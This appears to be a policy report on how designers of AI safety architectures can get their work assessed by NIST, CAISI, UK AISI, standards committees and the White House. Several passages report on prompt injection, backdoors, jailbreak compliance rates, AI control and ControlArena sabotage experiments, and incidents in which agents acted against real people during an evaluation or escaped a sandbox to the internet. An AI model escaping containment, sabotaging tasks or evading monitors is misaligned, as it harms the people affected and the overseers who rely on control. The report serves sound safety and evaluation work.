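| 800-4 | Monitoring of AI systems after release | Complete, March 2026 | Systems in use |
| 800-5 | Comments on the security of AI agents | Complete, May 2026 | Commenters' views |

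None of the five is a guide to judging a new safety architecture. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of 800-1, covers how developers should stop people from using their models to cause serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A safety architecture could be one of a developer's safeguards, but the draft's advice is about what the developer should do, not how to judge the architecture.

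The history of 800-1 shows that comments can change a text. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and NIST credited them with improvements to the second, which also added an appendix on ways to evaluate models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The coalition has an interest in appearing influential, but its account is consistent with NIST's.

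Comments that shape a draft may still have little effect if no final version follows. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* gives 15 March 2025 as the end of the second comment period and lists no later step. In January 2026 NIST was still citing the second draft.

The 800-2 draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks that software can score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the purpose is to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft focuses on what models can do, but many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as how well a model handles unusual inputs.

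800-2 comes closest to addressing safety architectures in its advice on AI agents. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, refers evaluators to 800-2 for problems specific to testing agents, including the design of scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act, so it is a large part of many safety architectures. Someone with a working prototype could use the advice to run a better test, but would still have to decide what score was good enough.

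The statistical report, 800-3, is the most useful of the five for testers who already have results. It warns that some common ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty. Suppose testers put 200 questions to a model ten times each, and it gets 70 per cent of the 2,000 answers right. If they treat the answers as independent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 2 percentage points. But if the model gives the same answer every time it sees a question, the repeats add no information, and the testers have only 200 independent results. The margin is then about 6 points when the score is used to estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind.

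NIST proposes a statistical model that estimates differences between questions as well as between AI models. It tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A designer who claims that a new architecture raises a score by 3 points should check whether the gain is larger than the margin of error.

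In the remaining complete report, 800-4, NIST notes that tests before release are valuable but that AI systems also need monitoring in real settings after release. The report describes the difficulties of such monitoring, drawing on workshops with practitioners and published research. It does not recommend a monitoring design, but someone proposing one could use it to identify problems practitioners have not solved.

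NIST seems to be moving this work into a new series, SP 2400. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is part of the new series and calls the old one "historical". The draft on uplift is numbered SP 2400-801. Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it, and researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same task but only one group the system.

A study of this kind could be adapted to test an architecture. One group would use a model alone, and the other would use the same model inside the proposed architecture. If the second group made much less progress on a harmful task, the architecture would be the likely reason.

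### The request for information on AI agents

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) is the clearest recent case of NIST asking outsiders about the design of AI systems. It appeared on 8 January and closed on 9 March. Its 24 questions, in five groups, cover threats to agents, security practices, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the environments where it acts, and broader matters such as research priorities.

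The notice requests comments on risks that come from the AI model inside an agent. These include indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and backdoors planted during training. A model might also threaten security without an attacker because it pursues the wrong objective. The notice excludes ordinary software faults, chatbots that do not act on their own, and general remarks about the security of generative AI.

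Several of the notice's questions suit someone proposing an architecture. They cover which controls could make agents more secure, whether in the model, in the surrounding system or through human oversight, and how mature those controls are. They also cover how to restrict what an agent can reach and how to undo its actions. The notice lists "agent design patterns with trusted models" among the new approaches already in use.

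A comment on the proof-checking design would directly answer the first two of these questions. Scientist AI fits less easily, though a commenter could describe it as a filter on an agent's actions. An argument that a predictor trained in a certain way will have no goals would be outside the notice unless the commenter tied it to the security of agents.

NIST accepted comments only through a government website and promised to post all relevant ones "without change or redaction". It asked commenters to attach copies of any research that was not widely available. An inventor therefore could not give full technical detail and keep it confidential. Publication can also prevent an inventor from getting a patent in many countries.

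More than 930 organisations and individuals responded, according to Cybersecurity Dive, far more than the roughly 70 experts behind the second draft of 800-1. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted over 80 substantive comments. Their list includes the large AI developers, cloud and security companies, banks, defence contractors, trade associations, think tanks, and researchers at Princeton and MIT. It also includes a few little-known projects, such as Aegis Protocol and the 18 Principles of Trust Framework.

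The most common request in those comments was for NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents rather than start a new framework. Many commenters wanted agents to have verifiable identities and only the permissions they need. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued that an agent needs at least one deterministic layer outside the model. Such a layer is ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same decision. In support, other commenters cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past models' defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

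This is a recommendation about architecture, and the proof checker is one example of a deterministic layer. Its inventor would have found powerful companies asking for the same general arrangement. But a simple list of forbidden commands is also a deterministic layer, so the companies' support for deterministic layers is not evidence that proof checking is the best kind.

### What became of individual proposals

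NIST published its summary of the comments, 800-5, by late May. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

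The abstract of 800-5 describes an overview of opinion and does not mention any individual design or any assessment of one. An overview can help a proposer see whether other people recognize the same problem, but agreement among commenters is weak evidence that a particular solution works.

In *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), Marina Piller, the founder of Experiential AGI, proposed a "relational architecture" that treats the relationship between a person and a machine as "the fundamental unit of agent security". Piller argued that access controls around systems with no lasting memory are not enough for agents that work over long periods and across many services. The comment's tracking number and place on the public docket show only that NIST received it.

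The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called NIST's focus on security "dangerously incomplete", because an agent that nobody has hacked can still cause great harm. The objection has some force, although the notice did cover models that pursue the wrong objectives, as long as the result threatened security. A comment like this, which asks the agency to widen its project, is harder for staff to use than an answer to one of their questions.

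Neither comment is on Wallsten and Lam's list, but small projects can attract notice. The list includes HAI.AI, and Wallsten and Lam's main findings name its JACS project, which uses cryptographic signatures to show which agent sent a message. It probably helped that JACS addressed a problem many other commenters had raised and was specific enough to describe in a few words, though we can't prove this from one example.

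### What the AI Agent Standards Initiative did next

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, three weeks before comments closed, so the comments can't have prompted it. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support standards that industry develops, encourage open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and research agents' security and identity. NIST will also look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines to help fill them, according to the Initiative's page.

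The Initiative also gave outsiders more ways to contribute. CAISI planned listening sessions from April on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that people who wanted to attend had to apply by 20 March and describe their experience. NIST invited comments until 2 April on a paper about how to identify agents and control what they are allowed to do.

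NIST has continued to work on identity. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong foundation of identity, and Booth (2026) set out principles for building one in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These are blog posts by NIST staff, so they carry less weight than formal guidance, but they cover how to design part of a system, which most of the 800 series does not.

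NIST's November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* also concentrates on attacks against agents and ways to limit the damage, according to NIST (2026). Its authors include one from Britain's AISI and one from ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, so outsiders sometimes help write NIST's documents as well as comment on them. In May more than 400 people attended a workshop on how to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the agency may now update its guidelines on responding to computer security incidents.

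An outsider may find it easier to contribute to a guide to attacks than to a debate about the best architecture. If a researcher finds a new way to defeat a proof checker, NIST can add it to the guide without deciding whether proof checkers are a good idea.

### Should NIST choose an architecture?

Many commenters would rather NIST did not choose a single safety architecture. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told NIST that rigid or early rules "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which work best. It prefers the approach it sees in aviation, where regulators set the results an aircraft must achieve and engineers decide how to achieve them. Two banking associations also asked for guidance that does not depend on one technology.

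Wallsten and Lam add that if NIST recommends one architecture for agent identity, every other company will have to build around it, and the company whose design NIST chose will gain a lasting advantage. Making the guidance voluntary may not prevent this, because courts could use it to decide whether a company was careless, government buyers could require it, and insurers could ask about it. Wallsten and Lam do not think any one company is about to capture the process, since the commenters come from many parts of the industry, but they want NIST to consider the effects on competition.

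Guidance based on results suits developers of new safety architectures, because an unfamiliar design can qualify if it performs well. But the required result can be hard to state. An aviation regulator can require that an engine survive a bird strike and test this by firing a bird into one. Nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a highly capable AI system has hidden goals. Where no such test exists, guidance may have to recommend particular designs or remain vague.

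### How committees write formal standards

Committees of experts write international standards, which are separate from NIST's guidelines. The main committee for AI is SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), which belongs to a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). SC 42 began work in 2017 and has produced standards on AI risk and on how organisations should manage AI.

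SC 42's members are national standards bodies, so a researcher cannot join directly. Americans normally take part through INCITS, a US committee that handles information technology standards under ANSI's authority and charges its members a fee. British researchers go through the British Standards Institution (BSI), which has its own AI committee. BSI committee members usually represent an organisation, but anyone can comment on BSI's public drafts for free.

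A project starts when members vote to take on a proposal. A working group writes a draft, and national bodies comment on successive versions and try to settle their disagreements. Each country has one vote. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs approval from at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all the votes can be against it. The process commonly takes about three years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

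The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, and a company can pay a certification body to check that it meets them. A certificate shows that the company has an orderly way of making decisions about AI, but its safety architecture could still be poor.

As of February 2026, "no consensus standards yet exist for agents", according to Schlenoff's slides for an ANSI conference. A proposer who wants a certificate for an agent's safety architecture therefore has to wait for a standard or help write one.

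In 2025, NIST began a pilot project to make the early stages of standards writing faster and more open through "zero drafts." NIST collects ideas from anyone who sends them, writes a preliminary text, and gives it to a standards body, whose members can change it freely under their normal rules. The first topics were the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems.

A zero draft lets a researcher influence a standard without joining a committee or travelling to its meetings. That influence may not last, because once the committee has the text, only its members can defend a passage that somebody proposes to delete.

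### Britain's code of practice and assurance roadmap

DSIT has taken one set of AI guidance through to a formal standard. In 2024 it asked for views on a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and 80 per cent of respondents supported its plan. It published the code in January 2025. Under the code's thirteen principles, which cover a system from design to disposal, developers and operators should assess threats, protect their supply chains, keep people responsible for the system, test it and monitor its behaviour.

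DSIT always meant the code to be the basis of an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body whose members include companies, governments and universities. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, less than a year after the first request for views. The process was quick partly because DSIT had written a complete text and had staff to support it in the committee. ETSI later turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which required a vote by national standards bodies.

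EN 304 223 is more demanding than NIST's AI framework in one respect, because it states what developers and operators "shall" do, so an assessor can check a product against it. But the requirements concern cyber security. The chemical plant's system could meet all of them, with secure servers and careful records, and still burst a tank because the engineers had described the pipes incorrectly.

Checking AI systems also requires competent assessors. DSIT took up this problem in a September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, in which an independent company examines an AI system and reports whether it has the properties its maker describes. Britain already had more than 500 companies selling some form of AI assurance, but buyers had few ways to tell good ones from bad, and the companies often could not get enough information about the systems they were supposed to examine.

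The roadmap discusses certifying the people who do assurance work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their companies. DSIT chose to start with the people, and planned to bring organisations together to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills an assurer needs. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This order makes sense because accrediting a company is of little use until there is a standard for it to apply.

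DSIT does not plan to judge each system itself. If the roadmap succeeds, the designer of a new architecture will be able to hire a qualified assurer. The designer will need to give the assurer a working system to examine and a clear claim to check, and to pay for the work.

### Who has time to comment

Large organisations have an advantage in these processes. A company such as Amazon or Microsoft can have lawyers and engineers answer a long notice, send people to the listening sessions and keep a seat on a standards committee for years. Pillsbury advised its clients to engage early and get legal counsel's help with their submissions, because NIST's guidance often influences regulators and buyers later. The firm sells that help, but the advice is probably right. An independent researcher has to do the same work unpaid, and often doesn't know that a notice exists.

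ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. A rule requiring a dedicated monitoring team for every agent, for example, would cost a large cloud company very little but might put a four-person company out of business.

In its notice on agents, NIST told respondents with "limited bandwidth" to concentrate on nine of the 24 questions, and said it would consider all relevant comments that arrived on time and followed its filing rules. Filing was free. The listening sessions, workshops and zero drafts also let people contribute without writing a long formal submission. Smaller organisations do take part. HAI.AI answered questions in four of the notice's five groups of questions, and in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) a coalition of civil rights and civil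 society organisations praised 800-2 and suggested ways to expand it.

These measures make it easier to send a comment, but they don't ensure that anyone reads it carefully. 800-5 lists five authors. If they divided 930 comments equally, each had 186 to read in the about eleven weeks before the summary appeared, along with their other work. Even a conscientious reader could not check a new proof or rebuild a prototype under those conditions. Whoever sends it, a short comment that answers a numbered question and gives evidence has a better chance of being read carefully than a complete theory of safe AI.

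## Government testing of AI systems in the United States and Britain

Someone with a working system can seek a government test of it instead of commenting on guidance. CAISI and AISI, the obvious places to ask, choose what they test and mostly pick very capable models from large developers. NIST separately runs a testing programme that anyone may ask to join, although its first tests have little to do with safety.

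### How a model reaches CAISI or AISI

CAISI can test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees. It has agreements with five companies, none of them a small developer. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, and had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

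The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that a developer may also hand over a version with weakened safeguards or none. Such a version helps testers find out whether a model can write an attack program, which they can't tell if it only refuses.

When NIST announced the agreements, *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the government had not disclosed their details. Outsiders therefore don't know how long CAISI gets with each model or whether a company can stop it from publishing a bad result. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary in August to explain press reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements.

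UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. As a research body, it cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased model, so it depends on the developer's cooperation to test one.

Neither institute needs special access to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers it learned in training. The institutes therefore choose which of these models to test. The AI Security Institute tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each, when it was released, was a candidate for the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities. A small team could meet that criterion only by building one of the most capable open models in the world, so an ordinary model would not qualify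 even if its architecture were unusually safe.

### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on how well the model can attack computers.

One part of the assessment gave models 41 tasks that involved exploiting weaknesses in software. The best possible result was a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target computer. Leading American models achieved this in 20 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 41 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar tasks.

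The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps across four subnets, or separate sections of the network. They had deliberately made the network vulnerable and gave the model initial access. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

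No one was defending the simulated network, so a company with working alarms and alert staff might have stopped the same attack. But a real attacker could make far more than ten attempts.

The institutes also looked at whether Kimi K3 would refuse. They found, in a passage that Khanna quoted, that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". The finding concerns safety as well as ability, but it doesn't identify which safeguard failed or suggest a better arrangement.

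CAISI's evaluations often cover more subjects. In November 2025, it tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. CAISI concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but lagged behind the leading American ones. Most of that evaluation would be of little use to someone designing a safety architecture.

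CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, is more relevant because it measured resistance to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A designer could use the same kind of test to find out whether a new filter lowers the 94 per cent figure.

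Testing very capable agents has become risky in itself. In the second half of 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", outside the simulated attack the evaluation was meant to measure. Testing laboratories therefore need containment systems as much as companies do, which gives designers of those systems a practical problem to work on.

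### Would either institute test a safety architecture?

Neither CAISI nor AISI appears to have a public procedure for small developers to submit systems for testing or for inventors to submit designs. A researcher can write to either, and a striking result might interest the staff, but neither has promised to test what it receives.

The institutes test safeguards on the models they choose, and they could test an architecture the same way. Suppose testers give a language model 200 harmful tasks and it completes 120. They then put the same model inside the new architecture and repeat the tasks, and it completes six. If nothing else changed, the architecture prevented most of the harmful completions. The testers would also have to give both versions harmless tasks, because a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

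CAISI's agreements make this comparison possible for large companies, which can supply their models with and without safeguards. An outside designer would need to bring both versions, and the testers might still have to repeat the work for every other model the designer hoped to make safe. An institute with few staff has good reason to prefer testing a model that millions of people are about to use. University teams can also work with CAISI through AI Forge, a research programme it runs with DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

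AISI comes closer than CAISI to studying safety architectures for their own sake. Some of its researchers work on "AI control", which means designing systems to stay safe even if the main model is trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker but more trusted model might read each action that a stronger model proposes and block the suspicious ones. AISI's staff research the designs that interest them, and this work isn't a testing service for outside designs, but AISI gives away much of the software it uses.

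### Inspect, AISI's free testing software

AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. It is open source, so anyone can download, read and change the code. Users need some skill in the programming language Python and must pay for the computing or for access to a company's model.

A basic test in Inspect has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the tasks and, where they exist, the correct answers. The solver attempts the tasks, and can be a model answering questions or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer decides whether each attempt succeeded. Inspect runs the tasks and records what happened in a log that other people can examine.

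For the chemical plant, the dataset could be 500 situations, such as a pump failing while a tank is nearly full. The solver would be the language model together with the proof checker and the fallback shutdown. The scorer would simulate the plant and check whether the pressure stayed below its limit. The engineers could then run the same 500 situations without the proof checker. If the pressure exceeded the limit in 40 runs without the checker and in two runs with it, the engineers could measure how much the checker helps and would have two failures to investigate.

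They might also find that the system shut the plant down in 300 of the 500 situations. A plant that is shut down most of the time is safe from overpressure but isn't much use, so the scorer should count shutdowns too.

AISI and the nonprofit Redwood Research have also built ControlArena, a set of tools based on Inspect for experiments on AI control. In a typical experiment, a model has a useful job, such as writing software, and a secret instruction to do something harmful, such as planting a backdoor in the code. Researchers choose a set of precautions and measure how often the harmful act succeeds and how much useful work the system still completes. Someone with a new monitoring design can add it and compare it with existing ones on the same tasks. Researchers could try a predictor like Scientist AI as the monitor once a working version exists.

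In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) added optstop to its free software. The tool continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are already precise enough. This would help a small team, which may be able to afford only a few thousand runs, avoid using them on questions that every version of its system gets right.

Running agents at home or in a university laboratory requires care. Inspect can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from other computers, but a sandbox can fail. In August 2026, according to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet while outside researchers were measuring its performance.

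When an inventor runs a test in Inspect, the result is the inventor's own, and it would be misleading to call it an AISI evaluation. The inventor chose the tasks and may have unintentionally chosen easy ones. Publishing the code and logs partly fixes this, because critics can add harder tasks and rerun the test. For most people with a prototype and no government contacts, running and publishing their own test is probably a better use of a month than trying to persuade an institute to test it.

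### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST (2026) announced its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme on 27 July. Unlike CAISI and AISI, AITE invites outsiders to submit models. The Technology Test and Evaluation Division, a different part of NIST from CAISI, runs it.

AITE keeps its test data secret. Developers train models on text and images from the internet, which can include the questions and answers from public tests, so a model may get a high score because it has seen the answers. If NIST never releases the data, developers can't train on it, even by accident. Keeping the data secret doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, though.

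The first three tests ask models to interpret images and reply in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the number of trials in each and how NIST scores them:

| Subject | Why it is useful | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Automatic tuning of tiny semiconductor devices that control single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's answers and the correct values |
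| Human genome | Checking genetic variants for use in reference data | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Spotting emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost, which combines missed events and false alarms according to how much each matters |

None of these tests shows whether a system resists misuse or has hidden goals. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will consider any model that works with the programme's software interface and meets its evaluation criteria, so a team could probably enter a safety architecture by packaging it to behave like a single model. But its score would only measure how well it interprets the images, such as whether it recognises a fire, and a proof checker doesn't help with that.

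Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules can ask to take part. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. The programme started with results from a single example model. In the first of four planned phases, NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of additional models and tests, according to the road map it published in July (NIST, 2026). It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and to run them automatically.

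NIST protects the models and data it receives as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret but has restricted access. It publishes the results on a leaderboard that lists each model's name, its scores with a measure of uncertainty, and the organisation that submitted it. A small company may want to consider this before it enters, because a poor score will be as visible as a good one. A good score is not an endorsement, and NIST warns that performance on its small set of tasks may not carry over to new ones.

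Safety researchers may benefit more from AITE by supplying a test than by entering a model. The programme also accepts "data providers", who submit an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. A researcher might offer 2,000 proposed valve commands from a simulated chemical plant, each labelled as safe or dangerous, and ask NIST to measure how well different systems tell them apart. Detection cost would be a sensible score, since missing a dangerous command is usually much worse than blocking a harmless one.

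NIST would have to accept the dataset first. In the early phases, it will choose tests based on how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects them to have. A set of labelled commands would be easy to add, but a test for hidden goals would not, because nobody knows how to label the correct answers.

### The earlier ARIA programme

NIST's earlier programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), came closer to testing a safety architecture because it examined whole applications and how people used them. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) allowed teams to submit chat applications based on "any combination of automated computing technologies". A team could therefore enter a language model together with a filter, and NIST would test the combination.

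The pilot used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. In one, a user asks about the television series *Friends* but doesn't want to know what happens after a certain episode. The application has to share everything up to that episode and hide everything after it, even if the user tries to trick it. The later episodes represent information about dangerous biological materials. The test also penalises overcautious designs by failing any application that refuses to discuss the series at all.

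The other tasks were planning meals for people with different diets and planning trips without inventing places or routes. All three tasks had the same three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave the application a short script of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it normally and then answered questions about the experience.

Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST. The final report scores examples from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk:

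| Application | Scripted prompts | Attackers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST (2025) warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different task. Comparing the levels of testing within one application is more informative. The trip planner looked very safe until people attacked it. The television guide got its worst score with ordinary users, so a designer who had prepared only for attackers would have missed its biggest weakness. The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts, but there were only eight, so a few difficult ones could have affected the score a lot.

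Human annotators judged the conversations for risk. In 111 of 964 judgements, or roughly one in nine, they could not tell whether the application had broken its rules. If trained people can't always agree on what counts as a spoiler, they will probably find it harder to decide whether a long conversation about chemistry gave somebody dangerous help.

AITE avoids much of this difficulty by using tasks with known answers, which software can score. This makes it cheaper to run on many models but limits it to questions with clear answers. ARIA could examine problems with less clear answers, but it had to hire testers and annotators. AITE ranks models in public, while the ARIA pilot named its participants in a report but did not allow them to advertise their participation or make claims about their performance.

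NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. A university or company can use it to organise its own evaluation, with scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users, without waiting for NIST to open another round.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

Two CAISI directors left within about three months. In April the government appointed Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced Fall out too.

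NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director of CAISI as well. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

CAISI also largely stopped publishing its test results. It had released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its findings. At least one assessment still appeared after that, the joint one of Kimi K3 in July. NIST continued to publish guidance, including drafts on testing.

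The government has a security reason to keep some results private: a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd (2026).

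Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. These aims are largely compatible, because CAISI could publish scores and the general design of a test while leaving out the instructions for an attack.

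The loss of the reports matters to designers of safety architectures even if CAISI would never have tested their systems. A published evaluation shows which attacks the government worries about, how it measures them and how well current safeguards perform. Without it, designers have to guess what a convincing test would look like.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November. That would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Even a well-run centre with $10 million would struggle to test every important American and Chinese model, and would have little left for unsolicited designs.

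### The White House and CAISI's independence

The White House has become more involved in running CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions on AI. CAISI also has a part in the administration's unpublished framework for testing frontier models before release.

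Two former officials told the Associated Press about a request that CAISI report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. This would be a serious problem for a testing body, because its results are useful only if people believe them. The removal of a director after four days makes it harder to trust CAISI if it reports that a politically favoured company's model is safe, because readers may doubt that it was free to report the opposite.

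Others think the closer relationship could help CAISI. If the president's advisers know and use the centre, it may get money more easily, and companies may take its requests more seriously. Under the old arrangement it had a small budget and little influence, so its formal distance from the White House did not obviously help it much.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can be part of the government and still publish its work. AISI is part of a ministry and answers to ministers, yet it regularly releases test results and has disclosed an embarrassing incident in its own laboratory. Ministers could still interfere, but outsiders can examine the published methods and ask why an expected report has not appeared. If CAISI resumed regular publication, with enough detail for other laboratories to repeat its tests, its critics could check whether the White House was influencing the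 results. By early December there seemed to be no news of renewed publication or a permanent director.

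## How the White House sets priorities and gathers proposals

OSTP's role in running CAISI is unusual because the office normally advises on technology and leaves testing to other agencies. If its staff like a technical idea, they can recommend it to the president, ask an agency to fund research on it or put it in a national plan. There seems to be no public case of OSTP judging an individual safety architecture.

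OSTP does much of its coordination in meetings. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the Energy Secretary met with representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They discussed the Genesis Mission, a presidential order for the Department of Energy and science agencies to adopt AI. A researcher working alone is unlikely to get into such a meeting, but anyone can answer OSTP's requests for information.

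### The request for information on an AI Action Plan

In January 2025 President Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. On 6 February a federal office that coordinates computing research published a request for information on OSTP's behalf, with a deadline of 15 March. The notice listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to copyright. Two of them, the assurance of AI models' outputs and technical and safety standards, were relevant to designers of safety architectures. The request was for policies the government should adopt, so a proposal to fund research on proof checkers was a better response than a description of a proof checker.

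More than 10,000 comments arrived, and OSTP made them available to download in April. They came from AI companies, universities, trade associations and many private individuals. The administration published the plan on 23 July, 130 days after the deadline. To read every comment in that time, staff would have had to read about 77 a day, including weekends, while also writing the plan.

Those comments are very hard to trace into the finished plan. The notice asked commenters to agree that the government could reuse their material without attribution, and the plan credits none of them. A match between a comment and the plan proves little when the idea is common. Researchers had for years been asking for more work on understanding AI models, for example, and officials could have got the idea from any of them. An unusual proposal that appeared in a single comment and then in the plan would be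 better evidence of influence.

OSTP has since sought comments on narrower subjects in two notices, neither of which offered to assess a design. In spring 2025 the same coordinating office requested ideas for a national strategy on AI research, especially for work that companies would not fund because it offered no quick commercial return. Many safety architectures fit that description. In September OSTP asked which federal regulations were holding back AI. The chemical plant's engineers could have responded if, for example, a rule required a human operator to approve every valve command, even one that a proof checker had already accepted.

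### From a line in the plan to a research programme

One of the Action Plan's more than 90 recommendations matters a good deal to designers of safety architectures. The Action Plan notes that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. It recommends that DARPA lead a research programme, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system safe even if its model misbehaves) and robustness against people who try to make the system fail.

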